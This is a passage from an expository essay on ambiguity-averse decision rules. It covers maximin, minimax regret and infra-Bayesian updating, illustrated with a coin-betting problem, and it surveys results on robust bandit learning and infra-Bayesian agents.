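Even a hint about the coin reduces the value of the change. An agent that has glimpsed the coin and is 80 per cent sure that it shows heads is in the same position as with the biased selecting coin discussed earlier. The best plan is then to accept bet 2 if it comes up and bet 1 a quarter of the time, and the change is worth only 2 cents.

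An agent that has already seen one coin can still prepare for the next. Suppose it has just seen heads and will face a fresh coin problem tomorrow. It refuses today's bet, then pays up to 5 cents to be resolute from now on. Tomorrow it may accept a bet identical to the one it just refused. It can explain this by its preferences when it changed, but someone who thinks accepting is right tomorrow will wonder why it wasn't right today.

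The kind of change also matters. If the agent only arranges to be forced to accept, it will want to be released as soon as it has seen the coin, and a seller can still charge it almost 6 cents for the release. If it instead changes how it chooses, so that it carries out its plans willingly, it won't want a release, but it has to remember the plan. An agent that changed itself on Monday and formed its range from scratch on Tuesday, like the one in *The Price of Relearning*, would have the same problem again.

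### Not knowing which bets will come

So far, an agent offered bet 1 has been able to tell whether a coin selected the bet. If it can't tell, it has to give the same answer in both situations. This is equivalent to having a biased coin select the bet, with probability 1 − s/2 for bet 1 and s/2 for bet 2.

If the agent can randomise, this costs it nothing. It accepts bet 2 whenever it comes up and accepts bet 1 with probability s/(2 − s), so it ends up with each bet equally often. The plan is still worth 5s cents. When s is one half, for example, the agent accepts bet 1 a third of the times it is offered and expects 2.5 cents. If it can't randomise, its best plan at that value of s is to refuse both bets.

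The agent may also not know s, the probability that it will meet the coin problem. If it knows only that s is at least 0.2, the worst case is that s is exactly 0.2, and the change is worth 1 cent. If it knows nothing about s, the worst case is that s is zero, and the change is worth nothing. It would then refuse to pay even a tiny fee for the change, although the change helps at every value of s above zero. A maximin agent therefore has the least reason, by its own rule, to correct the fault when it knows very little about its own future.

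### An agent that never updates

Another participant in the debate thought the problem came from updating, not from the rule. They suggested that an updateless agent, which chooses a whole plan before observing anything and then follows it, could use maximin expected utility without wanting to modify itself, at least for this reason.

The participant who had proposed the coin problem replied that an updateless maximin agent would pick its plan once, and that a Bayesian could have picked the same plan. The behaviour that distinguishes the rule, such as refusing both bets, appears only if the agent can update. The participant granted that one could build an agent that prefers its future actions to follow the rule. Such an agent would keep its rule on reflection, but it wouldn't be updateless. In the coin problem, it would want its later self to refuse, and would accept losing 5 cents as a result.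 Almost any rule can survive reflection in this way if the agent values following it for its own sake.

The second participant answered with an example. The agent cares about a single world, defined by a program that takes the result of the mystery coin as input. The agent may get only bet 1 or only bet 2, or the world may split into two copies with a different bet in each. The agent doesn't know at first which of these the program describes, but it works this out by calculation before choosing its plan. If it adds up the winnings of its copies, its options are worth the following amounts.

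| What the world offers | Worst case of accepting | Choice | Values of p that would lead a Bayesian to the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bet 1 | −6 cents | Refuse | 0.4 to 5/11 |
| Only bet 2 | −6 cents | Refuse | 6/11 to 0.6 |
| Two copies, with one bet each | +10 cents in total | Accept both | 5/11 to 6/11 |

The agent refuses a lone bet but accepts when the world splits. No single value of p fits all three rows, so this agent isn't equivalent to an updateless Bayesian with a fixed opinion about the coin. The second participant conceded that someone who already knew which world it was could design a Bayesian that acted the same way there.

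Whether the example succeeds depends on the calculation the agent does first. Suppose that before calculating, the agent gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third. If it had to choose a plan then, it could choose to accept every bet it was offered. Bets 1 and 2 would then come up equally often, p would cancel out, and the plan would be worth 6⅔ cents. Accepting only if the world splits is worth 3⅓ cents. The agent would therefore plan to accept a lone bet too, and would pay up to 3⅓ cents to choose its plan before calculating. Working out which world it lives in has the same effect as seeing the selecting coin.

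The original objection is therefore correct for an agent that chooses its plan before learning anything, including mathematical facts. But the objection assumes that the agent has probabilities for what the world will offer. Suppose the agent has none and treats every distribution over the three possibilities as possible. In the worst case for accepting everything, the world offers only bet 1 and p is 0.4, so the plan is worth −6 cents. The agent refuses lone bets both before and after calculating, and doesn't want to modify itself. An updateless agent can thus keep its ambiguity aversion if its Knightian uncertainty covers the offers as well as the coin.

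An agent that does have probabilities for its future offers may lose most of its caution. If it plans its whole life at once, and expects to be offered bets on heads about as often as bets on tails for the mystery coin, it will accept nearly all of them.

### Is expected utility the only way out?

Anyone who uses the sure loss to argue for expected utility has to show that nothing else prevents the loss. Epstein and Le Breton's result, described earlier, suggests that nothing else does. Rectangular sets of priors are an exception, but Halpern and Leung (2015) note in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that sets of priors are often not rectangular in practice.

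A dissatisfied maximin agent might consider a different rule, minimax expected regret, which Halpern and Leung study. An agent's regret is the most it could have got if it had known the state of the world, minus what it actually gets. Under this rule, the agent works out each option's expected regret under every prior and picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest.

After heads, an agent that accepts bet 1 has a regret of 50 cents if the mystery coin lands tails, so its expected regret is 50(1 − p) cents, which is at most 30. If it refuses, it misses out on 60 cents if the mystery coin lands heads, so its expected regret is 60p cents, which can reach 36. Under this rule it therefore accepts bet 1, and by symmetry it accepts bet 2 after tails. In advance, the plan to accept whichever bet is offered has an expected regret of 25 cents at every p, while the expected regret of refusing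 both bets can reach 30 cents and that of accepting only one can reach 33. The agent therefore plans to accept and still accepts after seeing the coin, so it would pay nothing to avoid seeing it.

This agent avoids the coin problem without having a single prior, but it can still reverse its preferences in other problems. Regret depends on which options the agent counts as available, and Halpern and Leung ask whether it should count forgone opportunities, meaning plans that its own earlier actions have ruled out. In their example, a student with an exam in two days can study today, study tomorrow, or never study. The rule leads the student to procrastinate only if the student ignores forgone opportunities. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that counts forgone opportunities never reverses its preferences if it learns nothing new about the world. If it does learn something, counting them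 is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reversals.

A maximin agent wouldn't choose the regret rule over becoming resolute either. The regret rule accepts bet 1 when it comes alone, so the maximin agent would give up 6 cents in its worst case to avoid a regret it doesn't care about. But the coin problem itself counts against maximin expected utility, though it doesn't favour a Bayesian over an agent that minimises regret.

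Other defenders of ambiguity aversion think the agent has no problem to fix. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a person may reasonably care about chances for their own sake, so that a half-chance of a prize is worth more than half as much as the prize. Someone with this attitude likes to even out the chances across the ways the world might be, and can do so by tossing a coin. They will avoid learning the result before choosing, because that would undo the evening out, and in a case like this the result wouldn't help them choose better. Bradley and Stefánsson say that citing this behaviour as evidence that the attitude is irrational begs the question.

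The rule's defenders are right that disliking useless information is not a fault in itself, and Siniscalchi's point about commitment supports them. Their defence is less help to an agent that has already seen the coin. That agent wanted an even chance of winning and could still have carried out the plan that gave it one, but it refused. Someone who values even chances has as much reason as a Bayesian to wish the agent had accepted.

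Some defenders of imprecise probabilities would object that there is no true p at which refusing costs 5 cents. In their view, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 means that the evidence doesn't determine a single number, not that p has a true value the agent has yet to find. The objection is fair, but the critics' argument doesn't need a true p. Whether the mystery coin lands heads or tails, an agent that accepts whichever bet comes up has an even chance of gaining 60 cents or losing 50.

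A more practical defence is that someone has to arrange these losses. People rarely meet a seller who offers a gamble and then its cancellation, and when they do, they have good reason to suspect a trick. This defence applies to the 11-cent loss but not to the 5 cents that a sophisticated agent gives up by refusing both bets. That loss requires only a coin and two bets. Greinecker and Kuzmics's trader similarly forgoes a profit by declining to trade after seeing the price, even though nobody is trying to exploit the trader.

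## How does infra-Bayesianism combine maximin with consistency?

A maximin agent that foresees the coin problem would give something up to become resolute. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, it would not need to, because its way of updating already makes it carry out its plans. The theory is about learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions and who judge each option by its worst-case expected utility. Kosoy and Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa. They now consider their original notation obsolete and refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

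Kosoy developed the theory for her work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The coin problem is a good test of the theory's update rule, though she didn't develop the theory to solve it.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which completely describes how the world responds to the learner's actions. Most proofs that such a learner learns to act well assume that the true description is on the list. This assumption, called realizability, is hard to defend if the world contains the learner itself and other agents at least as complex.

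Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice may face an opponent she had ruled out. Finding a general and natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open.

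An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every second bit is 0. The agent represents this hypothesis by the set of all distributions with that property, which is closed and convex like the set C in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lowest across the set. Kosoy gives this guarantee as the reason for reasoning about the worst case, since judging options by their best case would not provide it.

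The agent also has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses of this kind. It finds an option's lowest expected utility under each hypothesis and averages the results, which makes it less timid than one might expect. One reader pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, but he did not choose his policies with this in mind. Kosoy answered that one of the hypotheses can cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. If the agent gives a 5 per cent chance to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does, that hypothesis does not affect its choice, because every option is equally bad under it.

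How much the agent can learn depends on what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. If the mystery coin has one fixed bias, the agent can estimate it from past tosses. If the bias can change to any value between 0.4 and 0.6 before every toss, past tosses don't help the agent predict the next one, and it must keep assuming the worst bias in that range.

### The update

Suppose a set contains two distributions, A and B, and utilities run from 0 to 1. The agent observes an event that had a 50 per cent chance under A and a 1 per cent chance under B. Prior-by-prior conditioning rescales both distributions to a total probability of 1, which discards the information that the event was 50 times as likely under A as under B.

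The agent could instead leave the distributions unscaled, so that A has a total weight of 0.5 and B a total weight of 0.01. But then no option could be worth more than 0.01 under B, and B would nearly always be the worst case even though it predicted badly. This calculation omits the utility the agent expected under each distribution if the observation did not occur. If that utility averaged 0.5 under both distributions, the missing amounts are 0.25 for A and 0.495 for B. Once the agent adds these amounts, an option can be worth from 0.25 to 0.75 under A but only from 0.495 to 0.505 under B, so the agent's choice rightly makes little difference under B.

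Each member of an infra-Bayesian set is therefore a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Under this pair, an option with utility f is worth λ times the expected value of f under μ, plus b. The agent values the option at the lowest such number across the set. Before the agent has observed anything, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so the rule is ordinary maximin expected utility.

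Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the main step of the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, so λμL is the part of the distribution that remains. g is the utility of each history if the agent follows its plan. The term λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected utility of the histories that the observation rules out, and the agent adds it to the constant.

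A line of algebra shows why the agent keeps to its plan. Suppose that after the observation it considers an act with utility f. The updated pair values this act at

λμ(Lf) + b + λμ((1 − L)g) = λμ(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b.

The right-hand side is the value the original pair assigned in advance to the plan "do f if this observation occurs, and otherwise follow g". This holds for every pair in the set, so it also holds for the minimum. After the observation, the agent gives each act the same value it gave the corresponding plan beforehand, so an act that was best in advance is still best.

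The agent then renormalises the set by subtracting the same amount from every constant and multiplying every pair by the same positive number, so that a utility of 0 everywhere is again worth 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere is worth 1. This does not change how the agent ranks its options. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option and renormalising removes it, so the update reduces to Bayes' theorem.

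Diffractor and Vanessa introduce the constants with an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin landed heads, it gets 0 for saying "heads" and 1 for saying "tails", and if the coin landed tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

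Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails can only help. If the agent also says "tails" when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it says "heads" when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. So its best fixed plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.5.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that ignores the tails branch is indifferent between the two answers, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An infra-Bayesian agent has stored its expected earnings from the tails branch as constants, 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. With these included, "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" has the higher worst case, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

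### The update and the selecting coin

Suppose the selecting coin in the coin problem lands heads, and the agent had planned to accept bet 2 if it landed tails. For each value of p, the agent stores a constant equal to half the expected value of bet 2, which is what the tails branch contributed to the plan before the flip. The constants are 8 cents at p = 0.4 and −3 cents at p = 0.6. The heads branch also has weight one half, so accepting bet 1 adds −3 cents at p = 0.4 and 8 cents at p = 0.6. If the agent had planned to refuse bet 2, both constants would be zero.

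| Plan for tails | Choice after heads | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept bet 2 | Accept bet 1 | −3 + 8 = 5 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5 cents |
| Accept bet 2 | Refuse bet 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 cents |
| Refuse bet 2 | Accept bet 1 | −3 + 0 = −3 | 8 + 0 = 8 | −3 cents |
| Refuse bet 2 | Refuse bet 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 cents |

If the agent planned to accept after tails, it also accepts after heads. It expects the same 5 cents whether or not it sees the coin, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking. Unlike an agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, it does not have to drop any values of p. It still considers p = 0.4 possible after heads, but when it evaluates p = 0.4, it adds the 8 cents that bet 2 would have earned.

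The update also works when the observation is informative, as in Ellsberg's urn. Let β be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. Suppose first that a yellow ball pays the prize. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it stores a constant of 2/3 − β. A bet on black is then worth β + 2/3 − β = 2/3, while a bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − β, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent bets on black, as it had planned. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the constant is zero and a bet on black can be worth as little as 0, so the agent bets on red, again as planned.

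An infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism, as does an agent using Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, because its answer after heads depends on what it would have done after tails. The agent could restore consequentialism by setting g to zero, which means not caring about branches that did not occur. In the coin problem, it would then refuse both bets, like an agent that conditions prior by prior.

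The table also shows that if the agent expects to refuse after tails, refusing is best after heads, and the same is true with heads and tails swapped. So refusing both bets is stable under this update, as is accepting both, even though refusing both earns nothing and accepting both earns 5 cents at every p. The update preserves a good plan only if the agent already has one, so the agent has to compare whole plans in advance, as an updateless agent does, or it may settle on the worse of the two.

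Surprises also cause trouble, as they did for Machina's agent. If someone unexpectedly offers the agent x cents after heads to give up bet 1, it values taking the money at x/2 − 3 cents and keeping the bet at 5 cents. It therefore refuses less than 16 cents, though bet 1 is worth that much only if p is 0.6, the top of the range.

The constants can also make a maximin agent minimise regret, though Appel and Kosoy did not need them for this in the coin problem. Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the coin problem, this works if the constant for each p is minus the expected winnings of someone who knew how the mystery coin would land. With only bet 1 on offer, that is −60p cents. Each option is then worth minus its expected regret, so the agent accepts bet 1, as an agent that minimises regret does. But a set with such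 constants reflects what the agent wants as well as what it believes about the coin.

### Why listen to a past self?

After the coin lands heads, the present self is indifferent between the two answers, but the past self objects because its plan did better in the worst case. A reader of the introductory post asked why the past self should have any authority, since they saw no reason to think it was right and the present self was wrong.

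He sharpened the point by changing one number in the example, so that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads earns 0.1 in the second environment instead of 0. The best fixed plan is still always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5, compared with 0.3 for naming the side that landed up. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn nothing. The present self, which was indifferent before the change, now prefers "heads" by the maximin rule, but under the infra-Bayesian update the agent still says "tails".

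Kosoy replied that one could say the same about Bayesians. Priors are subjective, so one could also ask why a person's present beliefs should follow from their past beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and some philosophers deny that they should. She thought it was still worth asking how a past self would make its successors act if it could. A Bayesian would have them follow Bayes' theorem, and a maximin agent would have them use the new update. She also argued, on practical grounds, that designers of learning algorithms judge them by how well they can expect to do from the start, so an algorithm built to meet that standard should stay consistent with it. She granted that a past self may sometimes have reason to trust its successor's judgement over its own, for instance when the successor has had more time to compute.

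The comparison with Bayesians is only partly fair. A Bayesian also has to stick to an earlier opinion, but that opinion is about the world. After heads, a Bayesian can forget what tails would have led to, but the infra-Bayesian has to remember the plan and the payoffs on a branch it knows did not occur. The objection therefore has more force against the infra-Bayesian, and the reply will not satisfy anyone who accepts consequentialism.

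Kosoy's practical reason is better. A designer who has to choose a program before the selecting coin lands does 5 cents better, at every p, with one that accepts. The designer need not believe that past selves have authority in general. The designer's case is weaker in the example with the 0.1, though. Always saying "tails" is worse in the first environment and better in the second, so only someone who already accepts the maximin rule has a reason to prefer it.

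### What researchers have proved about learning

The update determines what an agent does with a set of distributions, but not whether the agent can learn which set is correct. Most of the recent theorems address that question in a simpler problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees an outcome after each choice.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied bandit problems in which each hypothesis gives every arm a set of distributions instead of one. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, renamed these problems robust bandits. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to prediction, with hypotheses that allow several correct labels for the same case.

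A robust bandit problem works as follows. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in the set h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it and receives a reward r(x, y). The learner's regret is

R = T · V* − E[total reward], where V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E[r(x, y)].

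V* is the value of each round to a maximin agent that already knows h*. Regret therefore measures how much the learner loses by having to learn h*. It can be negative, because the learner gets more than V* per round when the adversary does not do its worst.

The newest theorem, by Kosoy and Pathak, makes several assumptions:

- The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary Euclidean space, and the reward is linear in both.
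- Each hypothesis is a fixed number of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, which the average outcome must satisfy. The learner knows the form of the equations but not the coefficients.
- For every arm, at least one possible outcome satisfies the equations.
- The solutions cut through the ball of outcomes at more than some minimum angle, instead of just grazing it.

For example, a hypothesis might be that the first coordinate of the outcome averages half of x, with nothing specified about the second. The adversary can then choose the second coordinate freely within the ball. The last assumption matters because if the solutions only touched the edge of the ball, a small error in the learned equations could greatly change which outcomes seemed possible.

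Under these assumptions, Kosoy and Pathak prove that some learner has regret of at most order √T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the true hypothesis is. The learner's computing time grows polynomially with T and the size of the problem. If the number of rounds quadruples, the bound on total regret roughly doubles, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves. No learner can do much better, because regret of order √T is unavoidable in ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case. Kosoy's 2024 result had the same dependence on T for a wider class of problems but did not guarantee a limit on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalisations of their case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient learner.

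The paper first describes a simpler learner, with regret of order T^(2/3), that shows how the worst case can drive learning. The learner keeps an estimate, initially small, of which average outcomes are possible for each arm. It picks the arm with the best worst case under the estimate, plays it for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate to include it. The learner may never learn all of h*, but it does not need to, because the adversary can hurt it only by producing outcomes it did not expect, and it learns from those.

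This learner does not need the stored constants. In a robust bandit, nothing happens between the learner's choice of an arm and the outcome, so there is no selecting coin to see. The theorems support learning sets of distributions and judging arms by their worst case, but they do not test the update.

Aryal and colleagues implemented the update in what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. One of their tests has two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to that possibility. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always take the arm with the highest expected reward.

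| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, the caution of its worst-case rule led to about a hundred times the Bayesian's regret. These results again have little bearing on the coin problem, since the agent faces the same two arms in every round. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work and note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

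### Predictors and agents that change themselves

An agent's way of choosing can affect what happens to it if something can predict its choices. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a small sum. Diffractor and Vanessa represent this with a set of environments, one for each plan the predictor might expect. If the agent ever departs from the expected plan, it receives an enormous reward. An agent that considers only the worst case can therefore ignore every environment in which the predictor is wrong, so it takes the closed box alone.

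This device can fail if a wrong prediction keeps the agent from reaching the point where it could prove the prediction wrong. A driver might rescue a stranded hiker only if he predicts that the hiker will pay him later. If he wrongly predicts that the hiker won't pay, the hiker dies in the desert and never gets the chance to pay.

Whether an infra-Bayesian agent would want to modify itself is a harder question, and the algebra of the update answers only a narrow version of it. An agent that has chosen its plan as a whole expects to carry it out, so in the coin problem it has no reason to pay for a change in how it updates. This assumes that the agent computes the update exactly, knows what it would have done on every other branch and receives only offers it had planned for.

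None of the learning theorems covers an agent that can rewrite its own program. In a robust bandit, the arms and the learner's algorithm stay the same in every round, whereas a self-modification changes every later choice and may be impossible to undo. Kosoy has said that infra-Bayesianism is largely separate from the problem of traps, which are mistakes a learner cannot recover from, and a bad self-modification could be one.

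To predict how a modified version of itself would behave, an agent also needs hypotheses about a program as complex as its own. Partial hypotheses make this easier, because the agent can leave most of the program's behaviour open. But the worst-case expected utility may then be too low to justify any change, and nobody has proved that the agent could learn enough about its successor to raise it. In 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa listed reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself, among the more speculative uses of their theory.
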